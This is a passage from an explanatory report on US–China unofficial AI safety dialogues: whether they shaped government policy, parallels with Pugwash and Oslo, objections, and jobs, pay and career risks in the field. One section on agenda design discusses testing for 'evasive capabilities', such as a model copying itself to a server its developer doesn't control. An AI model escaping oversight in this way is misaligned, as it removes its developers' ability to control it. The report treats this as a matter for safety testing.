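The nuclear understanding is the closest match, and the seven-month gap is short. But the Pentagon's Nuclear Posture Review of October 2022 had already committed the United States to keeping a human "in the loop", so Washington did not need persuading. The dialogue may have helped persuade Beijing to say the same thing publicly. The published accounts do not provide the evidence needed to test that, which would have to come from the Chinese side and show who recommended the wording and when.

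The military understanding matches Fu and Allen's earlier principle less closely. They wrote about human oversight of AI-enabled weapons, whereas the presidents, by Bessent's account, agreed that no "major" military operation should begin without a human. Using a supervised drone that picks its own target might violate the earlier principle, depending on what counts as oversight, without being a major operation.

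The incident channel may eventually provide a better test. Sun Chenghao, a researcher at CISS, told Lim and Kok that the channel would benefit from designated contacts, emergency procedures and a way of classifying incidents. The Brookings and Tsinghua teams had already worked on risk tiers in Dubai. If the governments adopt a classification with the same tiers and definitions, the case that the dialogue influenced them will be much stronger.

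The dialogues kept people in contact. Brookings and Tsinghua held several rounds between the Geneva meeting and the May 2026 agreement, while the governments held no further AI dialogue. It is much less clear whether this contact helped the governments resume talks, since Mythos gave both a new reason to do so.

### A test inside China

The formation of the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) offers more evidence than the summits. It launched in Paris in February 2025 as China's counterpart to other countries' AI safety institutes. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025), written for the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, traces its origins using dozens of interviews and hundreds of Chinese-language media articles and party documents.

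Three of the people they identify as important to the association also took part in the dialogues. Andrew Yao convenes IDAIS, Xue Lan of Tsinghua has signed two of its statements, and Fu Ying led the Chinese side of the Brookings–Tsinghua talks. Xue also advises the State Council, China's cabinet. All three could bring ideas from the dialogues to the government.

Some of the wording matches too. The association's launch document calls for scientific consensus on red lines and for "early warning thresholds" for AI systems that may pose catastrophic risks. IDAIS had proposed early-warning thresholds in Venice five months before. The match is weaker in the Chinese version of the document, which calls for early warning about such systems but does not mention thresholds. Ideas may also have moved in the other direction. Xue led the drafting of a July 2024 Chinese report that called AI safety a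 global public good, a phrase that appeared in the title of the Venice statement that September.

IDAIS deserves only part of the credit. Some Chinese experts were worried about catastrophic risks by the late 2010s, and in 2021 the science ministry published ethical norms calling for AI to always remain under human control. The model for a national safety institute came from the British and American governments, which announced theirs at the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023. China attended that summit officially. At a Beijing conference in June 2024, Chinese researchers discussed having an institute of their own, and several groups then seemed to compete for the role. China might well have founded something similar without IDAIS, but probably not without the British and American institutes, since it was a counterpart to them.

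The association's influence on Chinese policy was also limited when the study appeared in June 2025. It had no apparent staff or budget of its own, and it did not test models, though some of its member institutions did. Singer and colleagues think the government backed it mainly to take part in global discussions. They see a hint of wider influence in April 2025, when the Politburo, the Communist Party's top leadership body, called for risk warning and emergency response systems at a study session. The association's experts may have contributed to that language, but nobody has documented its origin. There is firmer evidence that people from the dialogues helped build an institution for talking to foreigners, but they had not yet secured rules requiring Chinese developers to test frontier models for catastrophic risks.

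### What Pugwash achieved

Advocates of scientific dialogue often point to the Pugwash Conferences on Science and World Affairs. The conferences began in 1957, when 22 scientists from both sides of the Cold War met in the Canadian village of Pugwash to discuss nuclear weapons. They shared the 1995 Nobel Peace Prize with the physicist Joseph Rotblat, one of their founders. Rotblat and other participants wrote much of the early history themselves.

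Matthew Evangelista's *Unarmed Forces* (1999), a history of contacts between Soviet and Western scientists, gives a better test because it draws on Soviet archives and interviews. In one of its cases, American and Soviet scientists at a Pugwash conference in London in September 1962 proposed sealed automatic stations, known as "black boxes," to detect underground nuclear tests. That December, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered President John F. Kennedy a few such stations on Soviet territory. The proposal had reached a head of government within three months, a clear case of an idea passing from an unofficial dialogue to a government. But the two governments could not agree on how many on-site inspections to allow, so their 1963 treaty left underground testing legal.

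Soviet policy on missile defense took longer to change. At a Pugwash conference in India in 1964, the American scientists Jack Ruina and Murray Gell-Mann argued that defenses against ballistic missiles would feed the arms race. Soviet premier Alexei Kosygin still rejected that argument when US officials made it in 1967, but the Soviet Union signed a treaty limiting such defenses in 1972. Evangelista credits the scientists with real influence on the change. Soviet leaders also had technical problems with their own system and wanted to restrain the American program, so it is hard to tell how much the scientists contributed.

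Evangelista also found that the structure of a government affects how ideas get into policy. Few people could reach Soviet leaders, but a leader they persuaded could change policy quickly. In Washington, outsiders found it easier to get a hearing but harder to make a policy last. If China works more like the Soviet Union in this respect, a few well-connected participants may matter more than a long list of signatories.

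The comparison with AI is limited because governments controlled nuclear weapons, whereas private companies build most advanced AI, as Edelman noted on the Brookings podcast. Khrushchev could offer to put black boxes on Soviet soil, but a president who accepts an idea about AI still has to get companies to follow it.

### Evidence from other conflicts

Dalia Dassa Kaye's *Talking to the Enemy* (2007) studies security dialogues in the Middle East and South Asia. It divides their influence into three stages: participants change their own views, they spread ideas at home, and governments adopt some of those ideas. Kaye found much more evidence of the first stage than of the last. The US–China AI dialogues look similar so far. Participants describe learning how the other side thinks, but rarely identify a policy that changed as a result.

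The Oslo talks between Israel and the Palestine Liberation Organization (PLO) are strong evidence that unofficial dialogues can influence governments. Two Israeli academics began meeting PLO officials in Norway in January 1993, Israeli officials joined in May, and the two sides signed an agreement in September. The unofficial talks became the official ones, so their influence doesn't have to be inferred from similar wording in unofficial and official texts. But the PLO had sent officials from the start, so Oslo is a poor guide to what can be achieved by dialogues in which neither side includes officials.

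Ronald Fisher's collection *Paving the Way* (2005) describes how unofficial dialogues contributed to several other peace processes. It concentrates on cases that seemed to succeed, so it is useful for learning how such dialogues influence official negotiations but much less useful for estimating how often they do.

### Objections and replies

Some critics suspect that these dialogues are talk for its own sake. Former US officials have replied that talking is useful even without an agreement because it gives Washington insight into China. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) quotes Jeannette Chu, a former export control attaché in Beijing, who warned against losing the ability to understand where China is vulnerable, "much less how to exploit it."

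Chu was speaking about government talks. The argument applies to unofficial ones only if participants report what they learn and somebody in government uses it. But Chinese participants will say less if they think the Americans have come to look for weaknesses, and they also gain insight into the American side.

Another problem is that Chinese participants have ties to the state, so an American may hear the official line from someone presented as an independent expert. Singer and colleagues note that university presidents in China are generally party officials and that academics often carry policy ideas to the leadership. But these ties also make influence possible, since a Chinese scholar with no access to officials could speak more freely but would have nobody to brief. I find no way around this trade-off in the research on other conflicts either. Herbert Kelman, who ran workshops for Israelis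 and Palestinians, sought people who had political influence but held no office.

US policymakers in particular fear that technical cooperation could leak knowledge that improves Chinese capabilities with military uses. US export restrictions already cover the Beijing Academy of AI, whose leaders have signed IDAIS statements. Lim and Kok reported that in September 2026, three US agencies accused six Chinese companies of copying the output of American models, and that China denied it.

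MacCarthy and Schonander would limit official talks to shared technical risks and keep Chinese access to US models off the agenda. The same limits would also protect the most valuable secrets if an unofficial dialogue adopted them. But MacCarthy and Schonander also want the two sides to exchange testing methods, and a good test for dangerous cyber skills can show a developer which skills to train. Sharing contact lists and incident procedures carries much less of this risk.

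The complaint that nobody implements the statements is partly justified. IDAIS called for red lines in 2023, 2024 and 2025, yet the governments' announcements from Geneva to Shenzhen include no general limits on what AI systems may be able to do. In reply, Singer and colleagues point to ideas that spread without a treaty. After companies made safety pledges at the 2024 Seoul AI summit, seventeen Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Tencent, signed a domestic version. This shows that international ideas can spread to China, but the original pledges came from an official summit rather than a Track II statement.

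Official talks can also fail even after good unofficial preparation. Brookings published the experts' groundwork less than six weeks before the Geneva meeting, and the two delegations still arrived with different expectations. Hass recommends that the governments agree on an agenda beforehand. Unofficial experts can suggest one but cannot make either government accept it.

The incident channel could run into the same difficulty. Lim and Kok note that US officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts in 1999, after American planes bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade. Sun argues that the new channel requires only shared vulnerabilities, not strategic trust. Shared vulnerabilities may be enough to set it up, but officials on both sides would still have to decide to use it in a crisis.

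## Jobs, skills and risks for organizers and participants

The senior scientists, former officials and policy experts who speak at these dialogues usually have a job at a university, think tank or company and attend in addition to that work. Most of the jobs in the dialogues themselves are in organizing them. Program leads choose topics and guests, researchers write background papers and draft joint texts, interpreters translate the discussions, and events and operations staff arrange travel and visas.

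Newcomers rarely start as speakers, because organizers want guests whose signatures carry weight or who can brief a minister afterwards. In 2024, SAIF told applicants for a senior events job that its guests would include "senior politicians, academics, and CEOs," according to *Head of Events (Safe AI Forum)*. Recent graduates can instead help run the meetings or do research the organizers need.

### Recent openings and what they paid

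SAIF had nine staff in the United Kingdom and the United States in December 2025, when it advertised two jobs. The operations job was expected to be about 40 percent hiring, 30 percent internal systems and 30 percent daily administration (Harsimran, *The Safe AI Forum is hiring an Operations Associate/Specialist*). The events job covered venues, catering, translation, ground transport and negotiations with suppliers, with four to eight international trips a year (Thomson, 2025, *The Safe AI Forum is hiring an Events Associate*).

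SAIF has also offered research fellowships of 6 or 12 months that could lead to a permanent job. Effective Altruism New Zealand's undated listing, *Safe AI Forum*, suggests projects on platforms for sharing incident reports and on ways to verify agreements. Concordia AI, the Beijing safety organization, sought a researcher in Singapore to write about Chinese AI governance and plan events there. HiredChina's listing for that job, *Research Manager/Researcher, International AI Governance*, is undated but mentions work from 2024.

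| Job | Date | Experience | Mandarin | Annual pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAIF head of events | 2024, since closed | Events for very senior guests | Not required | $100,000–130,000 |
| SAIF operations associate or specialist | Closed December 18, 2025 | About 2–4 years or more | Not required | $68,750–96,082 (associate); $85,938–120,102 (specialist) |
| SAIF events associate | Closed January 4, 2026 | 2 years or more, or exceptional organizing skills | Not required | $68,750–96,082 |
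| SAIF research fellow | Undated | Original research on AI safety, governance or a related field | Not required, but strong familiarity with China wanted | $80,000–140,000 |
| Concordia AI researcher, Singapore | Undated | A relevant degree and 1–2 years' work, or a graduate degree | Professional reading and listening | Negotiable |

Concordia AI offered $76,000–108,000 for a researcher on AI and biosecurity who would spend at least 70 percent of the year in Beijing. Applications closed on November 9, 2025, according to Effective Altruism's *Researcher, AI x Biosecurity*. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank that has studied how to run Track II talks, offered researchers on its international strategy team $61,000 at the most junior level and up to $130,000 at the most senior (undated, IAPS's *International Strategy Research Role OR Research Manager*).

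The pay is reasonable, but openings are few, so someone who wants to work on these dialogues can't count on a vacancy in any given year. In 2026, the *Safe AI Forum* page on the job board of 80,000 Hours, a career-advice nonprofit, listed no open roles at SAIF.

### How the current staff got in

FAR.AI's short biographies of SAIF's early staff, Fynn Heide, Saad Siddiqui, Isabella Duan, Lilian Hughes and Conor McGurk, show two main routes. The first is research. Heide, the executive director, worked on Chinese technology policy at the Mercator Institute for China Studies in Germany and at two consultancies. Siddiqui was a management consultant and has a master's degree from Tsinghua. Duan interned at Google DeepMind. All three spent time at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a British research institute, before joining SAIF.

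The second route is through a professional skill learned elsewhere. Hughes, the head of events, had produced events for the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for AI, and worked at the Australian High Commission in London. Her biography mentions no work on China. McGurk, who co-founded SAIF, had led a team of engineers at Meta.

These five people are all at one organization, and their biographies don't show how many others tried and failed to get in. Still, none of the five seems to have started by speaking at a dialogue.

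Research jobs can bring people close to the meetings quite quickly. Saad Siddiqui supports IDAIS and looks for possible agreements between the leading AI powers by comparing their regulations and studying historical parallels, according to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Saad Siddiqui*. INHR, which takes part in international AI dialogues, offered early-career researchers a fellowship of five to eight hours a week. Fellows would write background research and summaries of expert meetings, and might join a dialogue. Applications closed on January 5, 2026, according to Effective Altruism's *Research Fellow, AI Policy*.

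Researchers with a more technical focus could apply for a three-month fellowship in Singapore that brought together people from East and West. It paid 5,000 Singapore dollars a month plus housing, and was due to finish on December 4, 2026 (HeySuccess' *The Singapore AI Safety Fellowship*). Applicants needed a record of strong technical research.

### What each skill is for

Mandarin is most useful for work that depends on exact wording. Only someone who reads both languages closely could have caught the mismatched definitions in the IDAIS London statement before publication. Concordia AI asked for Mandarin reading and listening skills, but not speaking or writing, which suits a job that is largely following Chinese policy and explaining it in English.

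SAIF's own language requirements vary. It has run two research streams at MATS, a program that pairs new researchers with mentors, and each has its own MATS page titled *Safe AI Forum*. One page listed native or bilingual Chinese among the traits SAIF looked for. The other called for a good understanding of Chinese AI governance but named no language. Operations and events staff and some researchers can do without Mandarin. Thomson listed translation with catering and audiovisual equipment among the things the events associate would coordinate, so SAIF probably hires interpreters for each meeting rather than keeping them on staff.

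Cross-cultural judgment is a separate skill. A delegate who goes quiet over a draft may object to it, or may need to consult someone at home. An organizer who guesses wrong will either drop a sentence both sides could have accepted or announce an agreement that doesn't exist.

Staff need technical knowledge to notice when a proposal can't be tested. A drafter who knows how developers test models would probably have asked to replace "serious" in the Beijing red line on cyberattacks with a number or a method. In the stream that sought Chinese speakers, SAIF also looked for people who could read technical papers critically and had turned governance principles into standards or tests.

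Besides writing clearly, a good drafter of joint texts can tell when softening a proposal further would leave governments with nothing to do. For example, neither delegation is likely to sign a draft saying that each government should let the other investigate serious AI incidents on its territory. Both might accept a sentence asking each government to name an office that will receive warnings of such incidents. The second version asks for much less, but an official could still act on it.

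Staff discretion keeps participants talking, because a Chinese scholar who doubts Beijing's policy aloud, or an American who doubts Washington's, may lose a position if a staff member repeats the remark. SAIF made its head of events responsible for information security, physical security, visas and guests' travel. Logistics can also affect the substance of the talks. If a delegation's only specialist on a subject doesn't get a visa, the session on that subject will be much weaker.

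### Designing one item on an agenda

Researchers also help to choose topics. One way to begin is to look for concerns that the two countries share, as *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (2025) does by comparing more than 40 policy and corporate documents. This can identify subjects that both sides are willing to discuss, but not whether discussing them would reveal dangerous information.

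Guest and Williams's list of lower-risk topics for Track II talks, written for IAPS, includes how to test for "evasive capabilities," meaning abilities that would help an AI system escape human oversight. This is one of the harder topics on the list to judge. For example, an organizer might consider a session on testing whether a model can copy itself to a server that its developer doesn't control.

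The session would be valuable because nobody can enforce the Beijing red line on self-copying without a test. Guest and Williams also expect few developers to release a system they know is dangerous. They think countries risk less by sharing these tests than by sharing tests of offensive skills, such as knowledge of biological weapons, because a rival would find it harder to weaponize an AI system's ability to escape control.

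*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) sets out four risks that an organizer can check the session against. The ratings and remedies below apply the paper's criteria to this example.

| Risk | How it applies to the session | What the organizer could do |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperation advances AI capabilities worldwide | Fairly low. Tests measure a model rather than improve it, though developers may train models to score well | Discuss what result should stop a release, not how to raise a score |
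| A rival gains more than the other side | The most serious. Methods for drawing out a model's best performance also help developers build better products | Leave out unpublished methods of this kind |
| Someone reveals sensitive information | Moderate. A problem seen only in very advanced models reveals that the speaker has one | Use only published results and public models |
| A participant gets an opportunity to do harm | Low in a conversation, higher in joint testing, which may require access to models and computer systems | Keep joint testing off the agenda |

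The second risk is easy to underestimate. Bucknall and colleagues give the example of telling a model to "think step by step," which greatly improved performance on many tasks. Testers can use this instruction to find out what a model can do, but some developers have also built it into their products.

With these changes, participants could still compare published tests, discuss what result should delay a release and decide whom a developer should tell, but they would learn less about how to run the tests well. Guest and Williams would also let participants share some unpublished insights about testing for evasive capabilities, although they acknowledge that this could help people build more capable AI agents. The narrower session is the better choice for a first meeting between people who don't know each other.

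The organizer could also replace it with a session on a common definition of an AI incident. Bucknall and colleagues judge that it is easier to cooperate on verification methods and shared protocols, including incident standards, than on testing or shared infrastructure. Agreeing on a definition doesn't require access to anyone's models, and the two governments will need one for their new incident channel. The risk is more political, since countries sometimes use standards to favor their own companies.

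Bengio, McGurk and Siddiqui are among the paper's 22 authors and have worked on IDAIS, so they had some interest in finding topics that rivals can safely discuss. The paper also compares the risks of each area but doesn't measure the benefits, so an organizer still has to decide whether a topic is worth the time.

### How promising is the career?

The most detailed career advice on this work is 80,000 Hours' *China-related AI safety and governance*. The organization recommends the path to people who are an especially good fit, but says its review is based on "a shallow investigation."

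A rough estimate from 2021 puts the field at fewer than 100 people. It multiplies two guesses, that fewer than 1,000 people worldwide worked full time on AI governance and that less than 10 percent of them were trying to improve coordination between China and the West. Because the estimate rests on guesses and is five years old, it is weak evidence about the size of the field now. Even if the field is small, one more person won't necessarily be useful. If there are few funded jobs, an extra applicant may only displace another.

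80,000 Hours expects the median person on this path to have little impact, because four conditions would all have to hold:

- the person is in a position to influence an important decision at the right time;
- the person has the judgment and expertise to improve it;
- advanced AI turns out to have major benefits or harms;
- coordination problems are solvable but would not solve themselves.

If the four conditions were independent and each had a 50 percent chance of holding, all four would hold about 6 percent of the time. 80,000 Hours doesn't give these probabilities, and the conditions aren't really independent, but the calculation shows why a typical career could achieve little even if no single condition is unlikely. The organization still recommends the path because the impact could be very large if everything went right, and because people who leave have good alternatives.

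### Risks to a career

Security clearances are the main concern for anyone who may want to work in the US government. 80,000 Hours cites Helen Toner of Georgetown University, who suggested that long stays in China or close, continuing contact with Chinese nationals could make a clearance harder to get. Dialogue work depends on such contact. However, the Boren Awards, which fund language study for future federal employees, list China as a preferred destination.

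A person's choice of employer in China probably affects their later career options more than a visit does. 80,000 Hours expects former employees of organizations affiliated with the Chinese government to have more trouble getting a security clearance than people who worked in China for foreign media. It also warns that working for the Beijing Academy of AI, or for a Chinese company under US trade restrictions, could limit later work with American partners. Only a small fraction of jobs at the think tanks it lists are likely to require a clearance.

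Chinese nationals can face suspicion both in China and abroad. US authorities have begun to scrutinize Chinese researchers' backgrounds more closely, and since September 2020 the United Kingdom has required security vetting for Chinese students seeking to do postgraduate work in AI. In China, studying abroad for more than six months may disqualify someone from certain public jobs, such as some police posts.

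Sanctions can also stop people from traveling. In March 2021, China barred several European and British scholars and institutions from visiting or doing business with it, including the Mercator Institute, one of Heide's former employers. Such a ban would make it very hard to organize meetings in Beijing or Shanghai, though Heide's later career shows that someone who has worked at a sanctioned institution can still run a dialogue.

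Leaving China has become harder for some participants. Rules that took effect on September 15, 2026 allow the authorities to bar citizens from leaving for violating technology trade rules and endangering China's industrial or technological security. Two weeks later, Bloomberg reported that China was extending travel controls on leading AI staff at private companies, and that some of their spouses and children now needed permission even for short trips. 黃 (2026), in *怕都跑去美國？*, relayed the report for the Taiwanese news site Newtalk and noted that it did not describe a complete ban. Company executives like those who signed the IDAIS statements may now find it harder to attend meetings abroad, and those who need official permission may speak less freely there.

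Foreigners may also worry about being unable to leave China. Chong Ja Ian, a political scientist at the National University of Singapore, pointed to the case of Min Zin, an American political analyst whom Chinese authorities detained in June 2026. Washington called the detention improper, while Beijing said it suspected him of breaking Chinese law, according to The New Indian Express' *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (2026). The article doesn't connect the case with AI dialogues, so it offers little evidence of how likely a participant is to be detained.

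People in this field can also do harm by accident. 80,000 Hours warns particularly against acting alone, since one person's mistake can set back everyone else. For example, a junior researcher might publish a private draft because they think the public should see it, and cause one delegation not to come back. A compromise that seems useful can also help someone develop or use AI harmfully. Consulting experienced colleagues before acting reduces the risk of a mistake like the researcher's more than the risk of a harmful compromise, because even experienced people can't foresee every use of an agreement.

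### Other work that uses the same skills

Knowledge of China is useful in many other jobs, including policy research, political risk consulting and work on other global problems. Translators can take contracts from publishers or research groups, though 80,000 Hours thinks full-time translation jobs in AI safety are hard to find. Events and operations staff have the widest choice of jobs because their skills are the least specific to China or AI.

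McGurk left SAIF and joined the grantmaker Coefficient Giving in August 2025 as chief of staff for its work on biosecurity and pandemics, according to Coefficient Giving's *Conor McGurk*.

Government work is the hardest alternative to keep open, because the experience that makes someone useful on China can also make it harder to get a security clearance. 80,000 Hours advises people considering a move to China or a change of employer to talk first to staff at organizations they might later want to join. Someone still undecided could start in London or Washington, researching published Chinese documents, and put off taking a job in Beijing.
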